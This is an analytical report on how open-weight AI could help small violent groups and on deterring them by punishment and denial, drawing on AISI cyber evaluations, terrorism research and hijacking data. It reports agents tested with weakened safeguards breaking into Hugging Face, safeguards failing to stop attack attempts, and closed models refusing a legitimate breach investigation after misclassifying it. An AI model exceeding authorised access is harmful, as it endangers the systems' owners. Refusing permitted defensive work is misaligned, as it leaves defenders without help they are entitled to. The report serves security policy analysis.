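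On the 32-step simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range suggests. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks, and it warns against applying the results to other fields such as biology.

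Later estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. An open model may not be behind at all on a particular task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A group with one purpose can choose the best open model for it, so the average lag may overstate the group's disadvantage.

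AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. While only closed models can find certain software flaws, their developers can let defenders use them first and refuse attackers' requests. That time runs out when someone publishes an open model that can find the same flaws. Suppose a closed model gains the ability in April and an open one follows in September. A hospital that learns of its flaws in June and needs four months to replace the affected software will finish in October, a month too late. The lag has to be long enough for the slowest organizations worth attacking, and many of them will not have access to the closed model.

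The window can also close gradually. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in three of ten attempts. A few months later, in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the network once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

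An attacker who has the weights can try again as often as his hardware allows. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The 10% estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success, and early failures on a real network might alert someone. Still, defenders cannot assume they are safe just because open models are unreliable.

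### The hardware a group needs

Having a file of weights is different from being able to use it. Large models run on accelerators, specialized chips with their own memory, and the weights have to fit into that memory. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte:

1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,050 gigabytes

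1,050 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per accelerator ≈ 7.4

The group therefore needs at least eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 for working memory, where data about the text being processed is stored. Processing long documents or serving several users at once can take more than that. The larger Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, at one byte each, would need at least 20 such accelerators. Llama 3.1 8B, with eight billion parameters, takes up about eight gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

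Eight accelerators fit into one server, which a gang with money could buy and keep in a back room, but most lone attackers could not. Hadley calls the size of the largest models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property," because the barrier disappears once somebody with enough hardware sells access to a modified model. A lone attacker would then need only an account, but would again depend on a provider, which police might infiltrate or shut down.

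Running thousands of agents takes far more equipment than running one copy of a model. One copy can serve several agents at once, because accelerators process many requests together. If one server with eight accelerators can keep 20 agents working at a useful speed, a group that wanted 2,000 agents would need 100 servers and 800 accelerators. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, the accelerators would use 560 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as several hundred homes. A small group could hardly buy, house and power that much equipment without attracting attention.

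A group can rent computers instead of buying them. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand runs with V4-Pro would cost about $1,200, which even a small gang could afford. But the rental provider would have a record of the customer and might notice the traffic, so a group would struggle to keep its use of AI private while running it on a large scale.

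### Publication, theft, leaks and copying

The simplest way for a group to get a powerful model is to download one whose weights have been published. The group takes no risk, but the model is usually some months behind the frontier, and everybody else knows that it is available.

A leak happens when someone with permission to use the weights passes them on. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave copies to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. This required no hacking, because many people outside Meta already had the weights. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but people kept sharing them. The largest LLaMA would fit on one of the accelerators in the example above, so many of the people who downloaded it could also run it.

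Theft means taking weights from a developer that has kept them to itself. In 2024, the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five security levels. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- Level 1 is enough against amateurs.
- Level 2 is enough against professionals who try their luck with modest effort.
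- Level 3 is enough against cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 is enough against the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 is enough against the same states when the theft is a top priority.

Most small non-state actors belong in RAND's first three levels. RAND described a crime syndicate's operation as about ten skilled people working for several months with up to a million dollars. A small group was therefore unlikely to steal a well-protected model in 2024. But RAND measured attackers largely by their people and money, and AI can now do some of the work of skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. A group with similar agents might operate a level or so above what its size suggests.

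In that break-in, intruders got into a company that stores models, but they did not steal a frontier developer's secret weights. Publicly confirmed thefts of that kind are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and may have commercial reasons to stay quiet if it does.

In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, without access to the first model's weights. The copy is imperfect, and making it takes computing power, training skills and enough questions that the provider may notice, so a terrorist cell would rarely attempt it. It matters to such groups mainly because companies do it and publish the resulting models. Distillation can help open models catch up, and it can produce a small model that has much of a large one's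 ability but runs on modest hardware. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. A copy would learn little about such work if the original model refused to answer questions about it.

A public release warns everyone and lets security researchers study the same model the attackers have. If a small group secretly stole a frontier model instead, defenders would have no time to prepare and might not even know they needed to. But a stolen model may exist in only one or two places. If police find the group before it shares the file, they can seize the machines and perhaps end the threat, though they could never be sure that no other copy existed. The thieves also have reasons to keep the model to themselves, since sharing it would reveal the theft, prompt a search for those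 responsible, and give away something they might sell.

Deterrence is therefore more practical after a theft than after publication. A government can threaten known or suspected thieves with punishment for passing the weights on, and it can offer them something for returning them. It cannot make similar threats or offers to the unknown thousands who lawfully downloaded an open model. But a theft by a group that nobody suspects is more dangerous in the short run, because a government would not know whom to threaten or bargain with.

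### The case for publishing weights

Even the organizations most worried about misuse accept that open weights also have large benefits. According to AISI, users can run open models on their own computers without sending private data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, adds that such models broaden access to powerful tools, though it finds no commonly adopted safety standards among their developers.

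Defenders have particular reasons to want open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that these models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Jernite argues against equating a model without safeguards with a harmful one, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some useful ones. This is especially likely in security work, because defenders and attackers can ask the same questions about a flaw.

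The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is another argument for open models. Businesses and government users in countries allied to the United States lost access without warning. The power used to cut off a gang can also be used to cut off a hospital or a friendly government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without their own frontier developers keep open models as one of several precautions. Anyone following that advice would want open models to be nearly as good as closed ones, so a shorter lag between the two helps defenders who rely on open models.

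It is less clear that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do. Zhang notes that a defender has to guard against every exploit, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers in the short term. Defenders can also use hosted models openly, and developers can give trusted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. Small violent groups cannot apply for such access, so they have more to gain from weights that anyone can download. The argument for open release is strongest where hosted access is unreliable or blocks legitimate work, as it did for Hugging Face.

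When it launched its benchmark in July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) rejected a ban on open models and instead proposed changes to how people test and distribute them. It wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release, publish the results, and give new open models to accredited testers first. It also wants repositories to exclude modified versions that fail an independent test. Jernite welcomed the benchmark but called some of the recommendations incompatible with open research. Repository restrictions would make modified models harder to find, but they wouldn't affect copies that people already have, and a determined group could look elsewhere.

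How much danger a release adds depends on what is already public. Zhang uses the term marginal risk for the increase in risk that a model causes beyond what people can already do. An open model no better than existing ones adds little, because an attacker could use those instead. The first open model able to take over a poorly defended network would add much more, and no one could reverse that later. Restraint by one company therefore delays this risk only until a competitor publishes something as good, which has taken between three and seven months according to recent estimates.

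## Deterrence by punishment

A government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can try to influence what they do with it. Criminal law does this by threatening punishment, which changes what a group expects to gain or lose by attacking. In a simple version of that choice, a group attacks when

s·V − c − q·L > R

- s is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- V is the value of success to the group.
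- c is the cost of trying, in money, time and effort.
- q is the chance that the authorities identify the group and reach its members.
- L is the loss the members then suffer.
- R is the value of restraint, or what the group can expect if it does not attack.

All of these are the group's own estimates, so police who would catch the attackers nine times out of ten won't deter them if they think they will escape. V includes only what the group wants, such as a ransom or a change of policy, not the harm to its victims.

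A hypothetical group has a 20% chance of succeeding in an attack, and it values success at 100. The attack uses resources worth 5 and carries a 50% chance of capture, which would mean a loss of 40. The group gains nothing from restraint. Its expected result from attacking is 0.2 × 100 − 5 − 0.5 × 40 = −5, so the threat of punishment deters it. If AI raises the chance of success to 30% and reduces the resources needed to 2, the expected result becomes 0.3 × 100 − 2 − 0.5 × 40 = +8. The group now attacks, even though the chance of capture and the punishment are unchanged.

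Leaving punishment aside, the attack is now worth 28 to the group. Restoring deterrence requires q × 40 to exceed 28, so q must be above 0.7. Before the group had AI, a q above 0.375 was enough. The table shows four cases, all with V at 100 and R at 0.

| Case | s | c | q | L | Result | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | −5 | Yes |
| With AI | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 40 | +8 | No |
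| With AI, and better policing | 0.3 | 2 | 0.75 | 40 | −2 | Yes |
| With AI, certain capture, little to lose | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | +23 | No |

The last row shows why policing cannot deter people with almost nothing to lose. Even certain capture subtracts only 5 from 28. Punishment can deter this group only if L exceeds 28, up from 15 without AI. Even certain arrest therefore no longer deters people whose L is between 15 and 28. A government can try to raise L with longer sentences, but at a 50% chance of capture L would have to exceed 56, and longer sentences add little for someone who already faces life in prison.

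The result also depends on how much AI helps the group. If AI only cut its costs from 5 to 2, the result would be −2 and the threat would still deter the group. Deterrence fails in the example mainly because AI raises an attack's chance of success, and the evidence of that is stronger for cyberattacks than for physical ones.

### The case that punishment cannot work

In 2006, President George W. Bush told the US Military Academy that terrorists "cannot be deterred," because they hide and have no borders or capital to defend. The security scholar Alex Wilner wrote *Deterring Rational Fanatics* to challenge that view. In an earlier paper, *Global Counterterrorism*, he traced it to the belief that terrorist groups are irrational, suicidal and fanatical, with no hierarchy or territory and so no obvious target for a threat. The argument has four premises, and each concerns a part of the calculation:

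- The state cannot find the members, so q is close to zero.
- The members have nothing to lose, so L is close to zero.
- The members do not calculate, so changing the numbers does not change what they do.
- The members expect punishment whatever they do, so R is as bad as the result of attacking.

Any one of these four would defeat the threat if it were true of everyone the attack depends on. Defending deterrence requires finding at least one person who is essential to the attack and for whom none of the four is true.

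### Whether the members have anything to lose

In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency asked RAND what members of al-Qaeda held dear and how the United States could put it at risk. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) replied that it was a mistake to treat al-Qaeda as a single entity. They divided it into leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, financiers and other suppliers, preachers, sympathetic communities and the heads of states friendly to it. They had little hope of deterring leaders such as Osama bin Laden, who had "already discounted retaliation," and thought that killing or jailing them was more promising. But some of bin Laden's financiers had wealth, families and social standing to lose.

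An attack usually needs several people, so a government may have to deter only one of them. If the financier withdraws and the leader cannot replace him, it does not matter whether the leader fears punishment. Davis and Jenkins suggest that even a suicide bomber's willingness to die depends partly on believing that his family will benefit, or at least not suffer too much. A state that respects the law cannot threaten his relatives, but it can stop them from receiving money for his death.

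AI weakens this argument if it replaces helpers such as programmers, who may have careers and families to lose. The members who remain are likely to be the most committed and to feel they have the least to lose. Davis and Jenkins were describing a much larger organization, with training camps and wealthy donors.

The premise fits apocalyptic sects and suicidal lone attackers best and criminal gangs worst, since gang members usually want to stay free to spend what they steal. Groups that need materials or a place to work still depend on suppliers and landlords, who have ordinary lives to protect.

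### Whether they calculate

A threat can affect a group that doesn't calculate probabilities, as long as the group attacks less often when its prospects get worse. Davis and Jenkins report that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, the risk that the mission fails. For example, a terrorist who is willing to die in a spectacular attack may be unwilling to die in one that guards stop at the gate.

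Davis and Jenkins also distinguish terrorists who seek action or obey a religious calling from those with practical political aims. Terrorists driven by the action itself will change their stated goals to keep fighting, while those with practical aims will stop once they no longer need violence. Davis and Jenkins place al-Qaeda's leaders in the first group and many of the people around them in the second.

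Political scientists disagree about how well terrorists judge what violence will achieve. Robert Pape argues that suicide terrorism has spread because terrorists have learned that it works. He examined eleven campaigns that took place between 1980 and 2003, and six of them coincided with significant policy changes by the targeted state. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counts small concessions as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% over the period.

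Abrahms studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 and found that they had achieved three of their 42 stated aims (7%). The Middle East Forum's *Does terrorism work, meaning, does it achieve its perpetrators' objectives?* credits Hezbollah with two of these, driving foreign peacekeepers and then Israeli forces out of Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers with the third, winning control of parts of Sri Lanka. Groups that attacked civilians more than soldiers consistently failed.

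Abrahms used the official list to avoid picking famous victories. But all 28 groups were still active, and a group that gets what it wants has less reason to keep fighting, so his sample may understate how often terrorism succeeds. Abrahms (2012) recounts that political scientists came to believe around 2000 that terrorism often wins major concessions, and that several later studies found the opposite.

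A group can reason about an attack and still misjudge whether it will work. Abrahms borrows the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between choices that achieve their goal and choices reached by reasoning. Abrahms's evidence concerns only whether terrorism achieves its goal. A group that overrates its chances is harder to deter, but a threat can still affect it. If the true chance of political success is 7% and the other numbers are those of the group without AI, the attack is worth only 2 before punishment, and a 5% chance of capture cancels that. If the group believes its chance of success is 30%, the chance of capture has to exceed 62% to deter it. A government can therefore deter the group by correcting its optimism, and Abrahms suggests that consistently refusing to reward terrorism would give governments a persuasive message.

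Abrahms (2008) goes further and questions whether terrorists mainly want political change. He argues that many people join for friendship and belonging, and points to groups that reject compromises, change their demands or carry on after their cause has gone. For such members, V comes from taking part rather than from policy change. They may therefore fear arrests and informers that break up the group more than a government's refusal to give in. That threat would not deter someone who plans an attack alone with an AI model's help, because he has no group to break up.

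Pape thinks terrorists judge the political returns of terrorism fairly well, while Abrahms thinks they misjudge those returns or want something else. On either view, terrorists respond to something they could gain or lose, so neither supports the premise that threats cannot affect them.

### What killings and arrests achieve

A government at war with a group can observe how the group behaves after punishment. *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (Wilner, 2010) counts Taliban attacks in the two or three weeks before and after the killing of each of four Taliban leaders in 2007 and 2008, then adds up the counts across the four cases.

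| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| Improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Gunfire and rockets | 180 | 207 |
| Total | 332 | 352 |

Although total violence rose by 6%, which does not look like deterrence, Wilner argues that the quality of attacks declined. Suicide bombings, which take the most skill to organize, fell by about a third, and the failure rate of improvised bombs rose from about 20% to about 35%. A larger share of the suicide bombers also attacked easy targets, such as civilian officials.

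The Taliban may have organized fewer suicide bombings because the organizers were dead or because the survivors were afraid. Only fear counts as deterrence, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. Wilner has some evidence of fear. After British special forces killed the commander Mullah Dadullah, the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, told senior members to stay out of southern Afghanistan because they were too likely to die there. But they protected themselves while continuing the war. Wilner also studied only four cases over short windows, and three of the deaths fell between May and July, when fighting in Afghanistan usually intensified anyway.

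Other research is no more conclusive. Wilner cites a study by Mohammed Hafez and Joseph Hatfield, who found that Israeli targeted killings had no significant effect on the rate of Palestinian violence. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the War on Terror*, writes that the few quantitative studies of recent American targeted killings have had mixed findings.

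Arrest is the relevant punishment for a dozen people in a city with a working police force. Wilner notes that many states say they would rather capture a terrorist than kill him, because prisoners can give information that leads to further arrests and a trial gives victims some justice. But capture is harder than killing and puts soldiers or police in more danger. Capturing a leader can do lasting damage to a group that depends on one person, as it did to Peru's Shining Path after police caught Abimael Guzmán in 1992.

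AI could make arrests less damaging to a group. The Taliban needed time to replace a skilled bomb-maker or planner. A cell that relies on a model for technical help loses less when police arrest its specialist, and a copy of the model may survive a raid that removes half the members.

### Whether they expect punishment anyway

Davis and Jenkins doubted that the United States could offer al-Qaeda anything in return for holding back, because terrorist organizations knew that the United States was trying to eradicate them.

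The calculation shows how much damage this does. Let r be the chance that the authorities catch the group even if it holds back, and assume that restraint brings it nothing else. Then R = −r·L, and the group attacks when

s·V − c > (q − r)·L

Only the extra risk of capture that an attack brings deters the group. In the first example, without AI, a 50% chance of capture was enough. But if the members think they face a 50% chance of capture even if they don't attack, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is 15, so they attack. A government that tries harder to capture everyone, whether or not they attack, raises q and r together and may not deter anyone.

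In *Fencing in Warfare*, Wilner argues that a state can threaten many people connected with terrorism besides the fighters it means to destroy. He also relies on intrawar deterrence, which aims to prevent a particular step during an ongoing fight. If a state intends to arrest a cell's members anyway, it would need to hold back a further penalty they still care about, such as a much longer sentence or the pursuit of helpers it would otherwise ignore.

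Israel lowered r directly in the West Bank. Wilner recounts a 2007 newspaper report on militants on Israel's wanted lists. Taxi drivers and barbers refused to serve them, customers left cafés when they came in, and fathers would not let their daughters marry them. Israel offered to stop pursuing men who handed over their weapons, renounced terrorism and agreed to surveillance for a probationary period. Hundreds accepted. Being wanted gave them a reason to stop, and the amnesty meant that Israel would no longer pursue them if they did. But Israel knew who these men were and could tell them what it would do, which a government cannot do with a cell it has not discovered.

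### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had much that small groups are supposed to lack: a founder, Shoko Asahara, who was a public figure; legal status as a religious corporation from 1989; and land, buildings and businesses. It still released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Afterwards it lost its legal status and most of its property, and in 2018 Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers.

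The sect therefore had a great deal to lose, but that did not stop it. One explanation is that Asahara's prophecies of a final war made success worth more to him than anything Japan could take away. If so, no ordinary punishment would have deterred him.

Aum's leaders also had reason to think they could escape punishment. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was acting against the sect, along with his wife and infant son. The police had still not solved the case by early 1995. After the deadly Matsumoto attack, suspicion fell on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the most seriously injured. Investigators were also cautious about moving against a religious organization.

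Then Aum's leaders learned that police were preparing large raids on the group's premises. The subway attack, two days before the raids began, appears to have been an attempt to disrupt them. By then, holding back would not have kept the leaders safe, so the threat of punishment could not give them a reason to do so.

Aum is strong evidence that property and a known address are not enough to make a group deterrable. It is weaker evidence that fanatics ignore the threat of punishment, because Japan did not make punishment seem likely until it already seemed unavoidable. We cannot know whether early arrests for the Sakamoto murders would have frightened Asahara's followers, but they would have put some of the organizers in prison.

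### Finding the attackers

Matsumoto shows how heavily punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. In the calculation, q is the chance of identifying the attackers multiplied by the chance of reaching them afterwards. If investigators have a 90% chance of naming a hacker but only a 50% chance of then arresting him, because he lives in a country that will not hand him over, q is 0.45, well short of the 0.7 needed in the example with AI.

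After a cyberattack, investigators try to find out which computers and programs the attackers used, who controlled them, and whether anyone else paid or directed those people. They look for reused code, shared servers, patterns in working hours and language mistakes. How much proof is needed depends on the response. A company can ban an account on suspicion, a criminal court needs much more, and a government considering force against another state ought to need more still.

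In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that AI might make confident attribution impossible in some cases. A state that fires nuclear missiles cannot expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect launches and scientists can analyse nuclear material. Attackers might expect to stay anonymous, however, if they use a sophisticated cyberattack or a biological weapon whose effects appear long afterwards. Generous and colleagues add that AI-generated disinformation could hide the perpetrator. They describe these as possibilities and give no actual cases.

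AI can also help small groups in more ordinary ways. A cell that uses AI can have fewer members who might inform on it, and it can disguise its work. Code from a model may lack the habits analysts use to recognize a particular programmer. A model can also correct the grammatical mistakes that reveal a writer's native language, or add mistakes typical of speakers of another language.

Investigators can also use frontier AI to translate messages, compare code samples and search seized files far faster than a team of people could. When the group uses a hosted model, the provider's records may link its activity to an account, a payment or an IP address.

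A group can avoid leaving those records by running an open model itself. Suppose a provider's monitoring raises q to 0.75, so that the group with AI expects −2 and holds back. If it switches to a weaker open model that gives it only a 25% chance of success, q drops to 0.5 and its expected result becomes 25 − 2 − 20 = +3. The group then attacks, because it gains more by escaping supervision than it loses by using a weaker model.

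Davis and Jenkins proposed one deterrent that would work without attribution. They thought people in the Middle East should understand that an infectious disease released in the United States would spread back to their region and kill huge numbers there, whether or not anybody identified the attackers. The warning might influence a group that cares about its own community, but it would not deter a sect that hoped to bring about the end of the world. It also does not apply to weapons that do not spread.

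### How a false trail could start a crisis

Mistaking a small group for a state could be much worse than failing to identify it and letting it escape. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had guided them. They had not tried to impersonate Iraq, but the timing made Iraqi involvement plausible.

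States have planted false evidence to disguise their cyberattacks. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korea, but researchers found signs of forgery, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Such a forgery used to require detailed knowledge of another group's tools. A capable model could help a small group study published reports on a state's hackers and imitate their methods.

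The effect on investigators is easiest to see with numbers. A government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival state attacked it and an 80% chance that a gang did. It then finds a tool that the rival often uses. If the rival would leave that clue 90% of the time and a gang only 10%, the probability that the rival is guilty rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If AI has made the clue so easy to fake that a gang would leave it 50% of the time, the probability that the rival is guilty is about 31%. A government that has not noticed the change will still think the rival is probably guilty.

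A crisis could follow even if neither state wanted one. If the gang damages a power grid through servers in the rival state, the victim's officials may publicly blame the rival before the investigation is complete. The rival would deny it, but so would a guilty government, so the victim would have little reason to believe the denial. If the victim puts its forces on alert as a warning, the rival may see this as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert. Voters and allies would expect a response within days, while careful attribution can take months. A hotline between the two governments could slow the escalation, but the rival would still have to persuade the victim that it was telling the truth.

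A sect that expects a final conflict, or a cell that hates both governments, might want the two to go to war. For such a group, the false trail would both reduce q and increase V. A gang that only wants money gains little from a war and would attract more attention by provoking one.

False accusations also weaken the threat against everybody else. If the authorities often punish the wrong people, groups face some risk of punishment even when they hold back, which raises r. Governments therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to wait for good evidence. But punishment that comes years later may deter few of the people considering an attack now.

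### Arrests and takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Most publicly reported actions against malicious users of AI are account bans by companies. A ban is a very light punishment, since it may mean little more than the trouble of opening another account. It becomes a serious threat only if the company's evidence leads to an arrest.

Police have arrested some people for crimes that involved AI. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on an internet café chain that exposed the data of millions of customers. He allegedly used ChatGPT to help with his program. His case fits the worry that AI will help inexperienced people do more damage, but he had plenty to lose and apparently did not expect the police to find him.

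Two American bombings in 2025 are harder cases for punishment. On January 1, a soldier detonated explosives in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, having shot himself just before the explosion. The police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. In May, a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The threat of punishment could not have deterred either man, because both intended to die. But Davis and Jenkins thought threats could deter suppliers, and in the Palm Springs case the authorities arrested another man, whom they accused of supplying the bomber with chemicals.

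These cases show that police can trace some attackers who use AI. The chance of capture is unknown, because nobody knows how many people used AI for similar crimes and escaped notice. The people who reach court may also be the careless ones, who used popular hosted products and left their questions on a phone or in an account. It is hard to find public cases in which police tracked down an organized group that ran a frontier-level model on its own hardware, so there is little evidence about deterring the most careful groups.

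Publicity can also have the unintended effect of helping criminals avoid leaving evidence. When prosecutors read out a defendant's conversations with a chatbot at trial, other people learn that these conversations can become evidence. Some may give up their plans, but others may switch from a hosted chatbot to a downloaded model that keeps no record for the police to request.

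## Deterrence by denial

A group that hides well enough to escape punishment can still fail to carry out its attack, or succeed and gain nothing. Deterrence by denial relies on the group expecting one of these outcomes. Writers on terrorism and security use "denial" for three different things:

- **Making an attack fail.** A gang that expects a hospital's defences to keep it out may not try to break in.
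- **Making success worthless.** A gang that expects the hospital to restore its files from backups has no key worth selling.
- **Withholding the means.** A company that refuses to sell someone a dangerous piece of DNA stops him from using it.

Only the first two are deterrence, because they work through the group's choice. Withholding the means is nonproliferation.

### What denial needs

In the attack calculation, the group with AI valued success at 100, had a 30% chance of it and expected a result of +8. If the chance of capture stays at 50%, the group holds back when

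s × 100 − 2 − 0.5 × 40 < 0, which means s < 0.22

Defences that cut the chance of success from 30% to 20% change the group's expected payoff from +8 to −2, even though the police are no better at finding anyone. Making success less valuable has the same effect. At a 30% chance of success, the group holds back once success is worth less than about 73.

A defender can deter attackers by denial without knowing who they are or where they live. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital from every gang that would have exploited the flaw, including gangs nobody has heard of. Denial can also deter attackers who do not fear prison, as long as they care whether the attack succeeds.

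However, most of the deterrence in this example still comes from the fear of capture. If the group expects to escape, or has nothing to lose, the 20 drops out of the calculation and the group attacks whenever its chance of success exceeds 2%. Denial alone is a weak deterrent to a gang that loses almost nothing by failing, since it can keep trying. Some defences may be good enough anyway. The Cato Institute describes a model of airline security in which terrorists have a one-in-50 chance of bombing an airliner in flight and about a one-in-150 chance of hijacking it, even under assumptions that favour them.

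The group must also know about the defences and believe that they work. Airport metal detectors meet this condition well because everyone who enters can see them, as noted by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices. Outsiders can see much less of a company's computer security, and the company has good reasons not to publish the details. Its security may therefore stop many attacks that criminals would never have started if they had known more about it. A novice with a confident but mistaken plan from a chatbot may also overrate his chances, and good defences will then stop him without having deterred him.

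### What happened to hijacking

Aircraft hijacking offers unusually good evidence on how attackers respond to defences. The economist William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* counted attempted and completed hijackings of American airliners and compared them with those elsewhere.

| Period | American aircraft | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 174 |
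| 1973–1976 | 11 | 56 |

From January 5, 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Six weeks later, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Cuba. Police also caught all the hijackers from 1973 onwards, whereas they had caught only 15% of those from 1968 within a year.

To estimate the effect of the new measures, Landes used data through 1972 to measure how hijackers responded to the chances of capture and imprisonment and to the length of sentences. He then forecast how many hijackings would have occurred from 1973 to 1976 without compulsory searches and with the chance of capture at its 1972 level. He estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 hijackings in addition to the 11 that took place, although he gives the upper figure as 60 in his detailed discussion.

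Landes attributed about 55% of this reduction to screening before boarding and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. Screening resembles denial, but it also carried a threat of punishment, because police could arrest a passenger caught with a gun. The split is also uncertain, because Landes assumed an 81% chance of capture in 1972 but elsewhere gives 60% for that year. Using a lower starting figure would attribute more of the reduction to capture.

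Landes also tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded by itself. He used the number of foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength and found that the effects of capture and sentencing largely remained. He estimated that catching 80% of hijackers throughout 1968–1972 would have prevented 68 to 78 American hijackings, while halving the fad's strength would have prevented 19 to 23. The searches, however, added about $194 million to security costs in 1974 dollars, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking deterred, not counting passengers' time.

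The fall in hijackings reflects both deterrence and prevention. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) and Landes both use records from the Federal Aviation Administration. The 2005 paper explains that the agency counted a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gate. The figures therefore omit people whom guards stopped at the gate as well as people who were deterred from trying.

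Dugan and colleagues studied 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003, and had the fullest information on 828 that took place before 1986. They found fewer new attempts after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. But when they separated hijackings by motive, they found that the policies they examined had significantly reduced only the non-terrorist ones. Many of the hijackers Landes studied wanted a free trip to Cuba or a ransom, so his results are a better guide to criminal gangs than to political cells or sects.

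Failure can also discourage imitators. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money and vanished. Landes counted seventeen later attempts at the same crime, all of which failed, and the attempts stopped by the end of 1972. By then, airlines had changed the rear doors so that no one could open them in flight, and courts were giving the hijackers very long sentences. Dugan and colleagues found that clusters of successful hijackings led to more attempts, but clusters of failed ones did not.

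### Displacement

Landes studied only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers had turned to other crimes. Criminologists call it displacement when attackers move from a protected target or method to a less protected one. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let the number of each type of attack depend on past numbers of every type, and they tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began.

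After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges all rose. Fortifying embassies led in the long run to fewer sieges and more assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to kidnappings and similar attacks as one for one.

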